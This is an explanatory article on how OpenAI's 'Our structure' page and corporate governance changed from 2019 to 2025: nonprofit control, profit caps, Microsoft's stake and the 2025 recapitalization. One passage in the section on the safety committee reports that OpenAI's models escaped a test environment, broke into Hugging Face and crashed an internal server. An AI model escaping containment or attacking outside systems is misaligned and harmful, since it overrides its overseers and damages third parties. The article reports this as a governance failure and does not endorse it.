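# How OpenAI's "Our structure" page changed, 2019 to 2025

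## What is the "Our structure" page, and how can its old wording be recovered?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity is still at the top of its structure. The "Our structure" page on OpenAI's website explains which entity owns which, who picks the directors, and what investors get. OpenAI has changed the text several times but kept the same address, so a link from 2023 opens a text from October 2025, and readers have to find the older wording elsewhere.

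Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Jessica Livingston announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. The backers meant to put in $1 billion over time, as Fan and Nguyen recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). Altman justified the nonprofit form by saying it left OpenAI with no duty to shareholders. OpenAI (2025) gave much the same account in a letter to California's Attorney General, tracing the organisation to a kitchen-table conversation about developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for humanity as a whole and not for private profit. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

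By 2019 donations had brought in only about $130 million of the $1 billion, the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Musk had left the board in February 2018. Expected costs were growing, and OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. Because a charity has no shares to sell, OpenAI set up a for-profit business under the charity and let investors put money into that.

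The business was announced in a blog post titled "OpenAI LP", dated 11 March 2019. The structure page came later, so a quotation from "OpenAI's 2019 structure page" is really from this post. Later readers could also misread the name "OpenAI", which the post said would from then on mean the new partnership, where most of the staff worked. The charity would be called "OpenAI Nonprofit".

### The entities, from the top down

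A limited partnership is a business with two classes of owner. The general partner runs it and is liable for its debts. The limited partners invest money, share the profits and stay out of management, and in return they can lose no more than they invested. In the 2019 post, the general partner is the nonprofit, whose legal name is OpenAI, Inc., and the limited partners are investors and employees.

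A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners also risk only what they invest, and they settle most other matters in a contract called the operating agreement. They can appoint a manager to run the company, and that manager may itself be a company.

OpenAI used both forms, and by 2023 the chain had four entities. At the top, the nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which existed to govern the companies below it. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP, where employees and early investors held their stakes. OpenAI LP was the majority owner of an operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft invested. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), OpenAI GP LLC was also the operating company's manager, so the nonprofit's board governed both for-profit levels through one small company. That company was a "disregarded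 entity", which the tax authorities treat as part of its owner.

The 2019 post does not mention OpenAI GP LLC. OpenAI may have added the company later, or the post may have left it out for simplicity. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz did not know what share of the partnership OpenAI GP LLC held, and Chan Loui thought that newer investors had invested through additional subsidiaries that outsiders could not fully see.

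Sources use different names for the operating company. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz call it "OpenAI LLC", as do Fan and Nguyen, while the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) calls it "Open AI Global, LLC". They evidently all mean the company Microsoft invested in. But a separate company called OpenAI, L.L.C. sits lower in the corporate structure, so the name "OpenAI LLC" is best avoided.

After October 2025, the relevant form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. Delaware's statute, which Fan and Nguyen quote, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. As they point out, the statute does not specify how much weight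 the public benefit gets, so the board decides. OpenAI's current *Our structure* page describes a PBC more firmly, as a company "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider the interests of all stakeholders. Chan Loui called the public goal "aspirational" and contrasted it with a charity's binding commitments.

She also warned that the term "public benefit corporation" can cause confusion, because in California it means a kind of nonprofit. Public Citizen's letter to California's Attorney General quotes state law on protecting assets held by "public benefit corporations", meaning charities. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company.

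On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed what it calls a recapitalization, in which holders of the old capped profit rights exchanged them for ordinary shares. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and now sits above OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors it appoints. At the closing the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. KidzSearch's *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*, a wiki page about an ownership chart, quotes disclosure statements that place OpenAI OpCo, LLC under OpenAI Global, LLC, and OpenAI, L.L.C. under OpenAI OpCo. The wiki's editors infer that OpenAI Global, LLC now belongs to OpenAI Group PBC, which they label "likely"; this is a sensible guess, but the wiki is a weak source.

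### The versions

| Date | Version | What changed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | "OpenAI LP" announcement | First account of the partnership and its capped returns | The post itself, still online |
| 28 June 2023 (date shown on the page) | "Our structure" page | The structure gets a page of its own; OpenAI GP LLC appears | Later quotations |
| About 9–10 December 2023 | Edited page | Microsoft's label in the ownership chart | Press reports |
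| 28 October 2025, or soon after | Rewritten page | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and ordinary shares | The page itself |
| 2026 | Rewritten page, as maintained | No change found by 20 March | A dated copy |

Two posts from the months before the rewrite are separate from the structure page, though they look like versions of it. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that its board was evaluating the corporate structure. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the for-profit LLC would become a PBC and that the nonprofit would stay in control. These posts show what OpenAI was planning, but not what the structure page said on those days.

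### Captures, quotations and the date on the page

People usually recover old web text from captures, which are dated copies of pages kept in an archive. The best-known archive is the Wayback Machine; law journals often use another, Perma.cc. A capture shows that certain words were at a certain address at a certain moment, but not when they first appeared there. If a capture from 1 May has one wording and a capture from 1 June has another, OpenAI edited the page between those dates, but the two captures don't show on which day, or whether the page briefly had a third wording in between. Captures taken closer together narrow the range of possible dates, but they still don't show why OpenAI made the edit.

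Pictures are the other weakness. An archive stores a chart or a picture of a document as a separate file, sometimes from a different day than the page around it, and a word search misses any words inside. OpenAI put important wording in pictures. The 2019 post says that the paperwork for employees and investors starts with "big purple boxes like this", and then shows an image. In a plain-text copy, only the label "Purple Notice" remains. A second label, "Corporate Structure", marks the place of a clause about the nonprofit's control. A search of such a copy for the warning that investing is like making a donation will find nothing, even if the purple box contains it.

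The ownership chart on the structure page was also an image, and OpenAI's best-known edit to the page was made there. OpenAI changed Microsoft's label from "minority owner" to "minority economic interest" without announcing the change or putting a new date on the page, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner*. Comparing the page's text before and after would not have shown the change.

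Journalists dated this edit more closely than most pairs of captures could. The Financial Times reported that the wording changed "over the weekend", after British competition officials had said the previous week that they were preparing to investigate Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI. OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works* reproduces the passage. Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*, covered the British scrutiny on Friday 8 December, so the weekend was almost certainly 9 and 10 December 2023. The date depends on a single newspaper's account, and the order of events does not prove that the regulator's move caused the edit.

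The "Our Structure" page was probably published on 28 June 2023. Public Citizen's letter of 9 January 2024 cites the page in two footnotes, both giving that date. The footnotes are good evidence that the page displayed the date, but they cannot rule out an earlier text at the same address, which only a capture from before 28 June 2023 could show.

The page's date doesn't show when any particular sentence was added. In December 2023 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website* quoted the page as calling Microsoft "a non-voting board observer". Microsoft got that role only after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, and the arrangement became public on 29 November 2023. OpenAI must have added the sentence in the following weeks, perhaps along with the new chart label. Yet Public Citizen was still citing the page under its June date in January. (IBTimes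 UK also reported that the timestamp had not changed, but its article shares phrases with Windows Central's, so the two are probably not independent sources on that point.) A footnote such as "Our Structure, June 28, 2023" therefore doesn't establish which version of the page was cited.

The same reasoning can date a capture from its wording. Fan and Nguyen quote the old page at length from a Perma.cc copy, and their account of it includes Microsoft's observer seat, so the copy must have been made on or after 29 November 2023 and before their article came out in spring 2025. But they also call Microsoft "the minority owner in the LLC", a label that OpenAI had removed by mid-December. Either their copy comes from the few days between the two events, or they took the phrase from somewhere else. The capture date on the Perma.cc record would show which.

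Two accounts of the page can be compared to check its 2024 text. Speaking after OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, Chan Loui listed five features that OpenAI had set up to protect its purpose. Fan and Nguyen list the same five in the same order from their copy of the page. The first is the nonprofit's control through OpenAI GP LLC, and the last is the board's power to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI. The match suggests that the core of the page stayed the same through the year, but doesn't prove it, since Chan Loui had written about OpenAI early in 2024 and may have been speaking from older notes.

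The opening line of the old page has the weakest evidence for its date. It called the structure "a chassis for OpenAI's mission" and described it as a partnership between the original nonprofit and a new capped-profit arm. The line survives as an undated description beside a link in an online bibliography, and it clearly belongs to the page before the rewrite. It is a reasonable guess that the line was there on 28 June 2023, as were the passages that Public Citizen quoted six months later, but a copy proves only that the words were on the page when someone copied them.

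The rewrite is much easier to date. The new text refers to the structure "announced on October 28, 2025", and that day's announcement, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, invites readers to learn more about the structure, so the new page probably went up at the same time. Longterm Wiki's *Our Structure* preserves most of the text as it stood on 20 March 2026, when the page named eight directors of the Foundation. Above that copy, the wiki's summary of the page describes a capped-profit company with returns limited to 100 times the investment, which fits the old structure but appears nowhere in the copied text. The summary and the copy share a single title and link.

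## How did OpenAI describe the nonprofit's control, and what changed?

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's board would control OpenAI LP. The partnership's first legal duty would be to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a list of principles from 2018, even if investors and employees lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts.

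OpenAI also wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", while staying committed to the mission "legally and personally". With this wording, it could later change the structure and still say it had kept its word. Whether that would be fair depends on how much the structure was itself part of the commitment.

On the 2023 structure page, OpenAI described the for-profit subsidiary as "fully controlled by the OpenAI Nonprofit". Directors had to act for the mission, and a majority had to be independent, meaning they held no equity in OpenAI. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

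Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quoted the passage on full control in a letter of May 2025. The letter links to a Wayback Machine capture of the page from 29 July 2023 and gives the page's date as "updated June 28, 2023". If "updated" was OpenAI's own word, the page probably had an earlier version.

Sam Altman had given Congress nearly the same list in May 2023. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) described a nonprofit that fully controlled the business, directors with a duty to the mission, a majority-independent board whose independent members held no equity, and capped profits. On AGI he went further than the page, telling senators that AGI technologies "are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", which is a broader power than deciding when AGI has arrived. The testimony is also firmer evidence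 than the web page, because OpenAI can't quietly edit a statement to a Senate committee. Neither list includes the 2019 rule that directors with stakes can't vote on conflicts, though the rule may have survived in the contracts.

In November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, recount that an executive told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die, and that one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That reply fit the terms Altman had described to the Senate, under which the nonprofit's beneficiary was humanity and not the investors. Although the nonprofit had full legal control, about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to bring Altman back and all but one of the directors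 behind the dismissal had agreed to go.

### The plan to give up control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which a public benefit corporation "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reason was that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. In May 2023, Altman had told the Senate that this existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

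Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published in April, focused on this contrast and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate why the safeguards of 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. Both officials had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds its charitable assets in California. The signatories argued that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose better than control of a leading AI company.

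On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the idea, which Fortune (2025) called "reversing course". The for-profit would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Altman told employees that the nonprofit's oversight and control of the for-profit "will not change". Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), its lawyers defended the 2019 structure by quoting a brief that former employees had filed in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, the former employees called nonprofit control a "crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy.

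According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

On the structure page it rewrote in October 2025, OpenAI says the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit". This is accurate about the past, because the December 2024 plan never took effect. But the page leaves out that OpenAI had spent four months publicly planning to end that control. It mentions "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general, but not that the dialogue was partly about nonprofit control. OpenAI's wording also implies that the control stayed the same, when in law it changed a good deal.

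### What "control" means in law

Until October 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the operating company through OpenAI GP LLC, so it could make any business decision itself. A controlling shareholder has less power. As the campaign Not For Private Gain explained in May 2025, shareholders normally elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as a merger. The campaign added that a PBC's directors must balance profit against the mission no matter who appointed them. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

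In its letter to California, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The company would also need the nonprofit's consent to be sold or to change its mission. The final terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and OpenAI signed on 27 October. The nonprofit's powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as it holds those shares. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give them up.

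The memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, because other shareholders can remove them too. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve-month period. On the structure page, OpenAI correctly says that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but doesn't mention the shareholders' power. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that shareholders could use this power against directors who seem too attached to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite", since the Foundation can fill the empty seat with anyone it likes. They are probably right for now. At the closing, Microsoft held more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation, so if votes follow shareholdings, the other investors could not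 have removed anyone without it.

The nonprofit kept the most control over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee effectively has a right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and is only an observer on the PBC's. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as lobbying, they balance the mission against those interests, whereas before October 2025 the mission came first in every decision.

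Much therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A board document from September 2024 details the committee's powers, but it is also unpublished.

The attorneys general attached other conditions. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, or a reduction in the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. The notice gives officials time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. A majority of the PBC's board must be independent, though the definition of "independent" has changed since 2023. Independent directors now must not be employees or managers, and the PBC board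 itself judges whether they have a compromising relationship or interest. Owning shares no longer automatically disqualifies a director.

In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with the old structure and with the December 2024 plan. On governance its comparison comes to this:

| Safeguard | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
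| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, it managed the business | No | Approval on safety and security; sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
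| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |

The last "yes" needs qualifying. In 2019, advancing the Charter's aims was the partnership's first legal duty. Now the PBC must publish the Charter as the principles it will use, but its certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter, and the campaign concedes that the promise does not legally bind the company.

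### Too little control, or too much?

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that directors will give way to investors. The nonprofit and the PBC have almost the same directors, so if the nonprofit's board fired the PBC's directors, its members would mostly be firing themselves. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars, worry instead that directors will give investors too little weight. Nobody outside the nonprofit's board elects its members, and the law lets them sacrifice a great deal of profit. Even where the balancing test applies, directors could give profit a weight of 20% and split the rest between the mission and other stakeholders. A court will uphold an informed and disinterested decision as long as some person of sound judgement would approve it. Directors whose decision fails that test owe no damages unless they had a personal conflict.

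Fried and Reiter base their warning on Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, where independent directors with a social mission could overrule the owner, Unilever. In 2021 those directors tried to end sales in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, and the Israeli licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter see Altman's dismissal as a similar case, because investors nearly lost their whole investment and the researchers most concerned about safety later left.

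Both sides describe nearly the same law. Except on safety and security, directors can favour profit or the mission and nobody can easily stop them. The two sides disagree about what the directors will do with that freedom. The campaigners have the better case on this point, and Fried and Reiter partly agree. They doubt that a repeat of 2023 is likely soon, because OpenAI presumably chose the new directors to behave differently and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere.

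Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) finds that the leading AI companies have different legal structures but all settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. The dismissal of Altman counts against Weissman's claim, even though it failed. So does Kolter's testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, a suit Musk filed in August 2024. Kolter said that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had held up others, and that it had met no pushback.

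Not For Private Gain (2026) included that testimony in its assessment of the first year and contrasted it with a much worse episode. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. These were safety and security decisions, in which only the mission was supposed to count. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but the campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help its part-time directors with oversight. This lack of staff may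 matter more than any of the legal limits on the committee's power, because the committee can't halt what it doesn't know about.

### The mission, AGI and the board list

OpenAI also made smaller edits, including one to its stated mission. The 2023 page gave the mission as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". The current page drops "safe" and says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fried and Reiter treat the longer wording as the 2019 mission, but the 2019 post already had the shorter sentence, followed by a clause about "attempting to build safe AGI". The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation also had the shorter version, and the California memorandum keeps it, so the nonprofit's legal mission did not lose the word "safe" in 2025.

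The for-profit's mission changed. The old operating agreement committed the company to ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed". The PBC's certificate has the shorter mission and adds that the company "may" support safe development. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement between its tax filings for 2023 and 2024. The rule on safety and security decisions probably protects more than the word "safe" did, but OpenAI accepted that rule because the attorneys general required it.

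The page no longer mentions the board's power to declare AGI. That power mattered because, under the contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's licences would end once the board declared AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. This left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market if it thought that would be better for humanity. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights extend to AGI, and an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. The contract's AGI clause ended in April 2026.

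The list of directors shows that OpenAI does maintain the page. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary, was on it in October 2025. Fried and Reiter looked at the page on 9 December 2025 and found eight directors, without Summers, so OpenAI removed his name within six weeks of the rewrite. By November 2026 the page listed eleven. OpenAI had added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked there, and two chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince. In September, Not For Private Gain had pointed out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. It mentioned no other new directors, which suggests that Christiano joined later.

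The campaign also complained that Kolter was still the only director who served only on the nonprofit's board. California's memorandum required a second by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. In November, the page had an updated list of names but still included OpenAI's promise that a second director would move to serving only on the nonprofit's board "within one year". Either OpenAI had missed the deadline, or it had updated the names without removing the old promise.

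## What happened to the limits on investors' profits?

A profit cap limited an investor's total return to a multiple of the money they put in. In the first funding round the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's cap on profits always varied by investor. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it negotiated the cap in advance with each limited partner. It called a cap of 100 times the investment "commensurate with the risks" and expected lower multiples in later rounds. It also expected the nonprofit to get most of the money, because a successful OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees.

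Many people remember the 100x cap but forget the other terms. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, says its writer had made this mistake. It cites Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It is less clear how caps worked for employees, since a multiple of an investment means little for someone who invested nothing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged in court in 2026 that he held a stake worth $30 billion without having invested any money, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

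On the 2023 structure page, OpenAI said it capped the profit allocated to investors and employees, including Microsoft, and that everything above the cap would return to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The page didn't give the multiples used for the caps or the total OpenAI might owe before the nonprofit received anything, so readers couldn't tell whether that would happen after $50 billion of profit or $1 trillion. OpenAI also didn't say on the page whether the caps could change.

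The caps may well have been due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The forum post cites 2023 reports of this in The Information and The Economist, and adds that OpenAI had never acknowledged it. At that rate a cap would double in under four years and grow sixfold in ten. The reports are unconfirmed, and the October 2025 recapitalization ended the caps before they could have risen much. The reported increases still affect any estimate of what the nonprofit gave up, because a cap that grows by 20% a year may never limit investors' profits if those profits come late.

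### From "minority owner" to "minority economic interest"

In December 2023, OpenAI edited the page without announcing it, changing its description of Microsoft from a "minority owner" to the holder of a "minority economic interest", a term that describes different rights.

The old label had encouraged people to think of Microsoft as a shareholder. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, dragonwriter, summarised the page as showing that Microsoft and a holding company "co-own" the operating company. Press reports that year had suggested Microsoft could end up with a 49% stake. According to the Financial Times article that reported the edit, Microsoft instead had a right to up to 49% of one subsidiary's profit until it reached its cap. OpenAI's other backers didn't hold conventional shares either, and investors buying in at a valuation of $86 billion would get the same kind of deal.

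The old chart may have been wrong. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had changed the words to clarify Microsoft's position and that the underlying agreement was the same. Windows Central inferred from the Financial Times article that the earlier chart had been incorrect. OpenAI's later accounts also fit this reading. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that, before the recapitalization, investors held "convertible interest rights" instead of ordinary equity, and that these rights counted as liabilities under accounting rules. But "wrong" may be too strong, because people commonly call anyone with a stake in an LLC an owner, even if the stake carries no vote.

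The other explanation is that regulators prompted the edit. On Friday 8 December, the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023) described how Microsoft hoped to persuade competition officials that it did not control OpenAI by arguing that it owned no traditional stake in the company. Microsoft said the same day that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI". Yet OpenAI's website was calling Microsoft an owner, and OpenAI removed the word by the end of the weekend. Windows Central wrote that the US Federal Trade Commission's interest had "likely led to the change". The British regulator's announcement fits the timing at least as well.

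Both explanations are probably right. The label was imprecise for at least five months, and OpenAI corrected it when it became awkward. The correction could not have settled the regulators' question, because the British authority said it would look for "material influence" or de facto control as well as a majority of votes. A company can have influence without owning shares, and Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was about to send an observer to its board.

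The distinction disappeared in October 2025. Microsoft then described its holding as roughly 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $135 billion, in a statement quoted by Sherwood News.

### Why OpenAI removed the caps

By late 2024 the structure was "getting in the way of raising more money", as Fortune (2024) put it. That October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly take their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank made its approval of $22.5 billion depend on OpenAI completing the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Sherwood News puts the amount at risk at $20 billion and the deadline at the end of the year.

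By 2025, keeping the old structure could have cost OpenAI well over $20 billion. Reports at the time described the conditions as deadlines for ending the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI removed the profit caps, and SoftBank still paid. This suggests that investors cared more about the limit on their profits than about who appointed the directors.

Altman gave a different reason in his May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies", so everyone would have ordinary stock. He didn't explain why the number of companies mattered, but the reason is presumably competition. A company that alone possessed AGI could earn almost unlimited profits, and a cap would stop a few investors from taking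 them. If several companies have AGI, competing on price keeps their profits lower, so a cap adds complexity but rarely affects anyone.

But if profits were never going to reach the caps, investors would have lost nothing by keeping them, and had little reason to make their money conditional on a new structure. Investors who want a cap removed presumably think profits might exceed it. One person familiar with the company told the Financial Times in 2023 that the structure "only makes sense" because the gains from AGI might exceed the caps.

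Altman's point about complexity is stronger. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025) that different investors had rights to different cash flows from future profits. Such rights are hard to price and trade. According to Fortune, Altman told reporters that better access to capital would make it easier to pursue mergers and acquisitions and "other normal things companies would do". A stock market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027, is also something companies normally do. But none of this shows that the nonprofit got a fair price for its rights.

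### What the nonprofit received in exchange

In September 2025 OpenAI said only that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The structure page, rewritten in October, puts the stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI says on the page that all holders now have "the same type of traditional stock" and share proportionally in any increase in value. The page doesn't mention that profits were once capped, or that the nonprofit used to own everything above the caps.

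The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire shares later at a set price. It will get shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number increases the further the price is above that level. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI doesn't say on the page how many shares the Foundation could get through the warrant. But its claim that the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" depends on the warrant, because Microsoft held slightly more stock at the closing.

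The Foundation's first tax filing since the recapitalization put its holdings at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million.

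The 26% figure is out of date, although Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* still used it in spring 2026. When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and said the Foundation's stake was now worth "over $180 billion" (OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026)). The round grew to $122 billion in March. If the Foundation held 26% before the round, worth about $190 billion, it would have held about 22% afterwards.

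A further funding round in November could reach $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point. The stake is therefore probably 21% or 22%, worth around $270 billion at the latest valuation. Stock issued to employees or used for acquisitions would reduce the stake further. The share price has risen less than the valuation because there are now more shares. By the same arithmetic, the price has a little more than doubled since the closing, so it is still far from the warrant's threshold.

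### Which terms pay the nonprofit more?

Whether the exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI pays out to its owners over time. Let T be that total, and C the total that investors and employees could claim under their caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received T − C, or nothing if T was below C. Under the new terms, it receives 26% of T from the first dollar. The two amounts are equal when T − C = 0.26T, or T = C/0.74. If T is higher than that, the nonprofit would have received more under the old terms.

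OpenAI never published the total limit on investors' profits. One reported total is $100 billion, but Rose Chan Loui estimated in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that Microsoft alone might be entitled to $1 trillion.

| Total payouts (T) | Old terms, C = $100 billion | Old terms, C = $1 trillion | New terms, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | Nothing | $35 billion |
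| $500 billion | $400 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two values of C, $1 trillion and $100 billion, differ mainly because they are based on different multiples. A trillion dollars is 100 times the $10 billion Microsoft agreed to invest in January 2023. But the multiple of 100 was for the first round, and Altman had spoken of single-digit multiples two years before that deal. Microsoft's total commitment was up to $13 billion, so even if it had held every capped claim, a C of $100 billion would mean a multiple of just under 8. The lower value is therefore more believable for 2023.

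Because nobody knows what T will be, the old terms are worth more than they look. Suppose C is $1 trillion, and OpenAI has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The old terms are then worth $400 billion on average, a tenth of the $4 trillion above C, while the new terms are worth $130 billion. The average payout is $500 billion, a level at which the table seems to show that the old terms are worthless. The nonprofit's old right paid off in the extreme outcomes that OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

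The calculation leaves out the warrant, which would add to the last column only at the top of the range. It also leaves out dilution, which would reduce that column. With a 22% share, the old terms become better for the nonprofit at a slightly lower T, $128 billion or $1.28 trillion. The nonprofit may also have held some equity in the old structure, which would have paid it something even when T was below C.

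Timing favours the new terms because shares have a value now, whereas the nonprofit, which the calculation assumes was last in line, might have waited decades for its first payment under the old terms. If the caps did rise by 20% a year and OpenAI paid nobody until 2035, a C of $100 billion would have grown to about $620 billion. The old terms would then have paid the nonprofit more only above roughly $840 billion.

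C would also have grown with each new investment. If OpenAI had raised the $122 billion of early 2026 with a cap of five times the investment, that round would have added $610 billion to the claims ahead of the nonprofit's.

### Did investors gain at the charity's expense?

At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit, Musk said the for-profit had taken the "super majority" of the nonprofit's value, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. Brockman replied that OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history, with equity worth over $150 billion. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, and that the jury sided with OpenAI.

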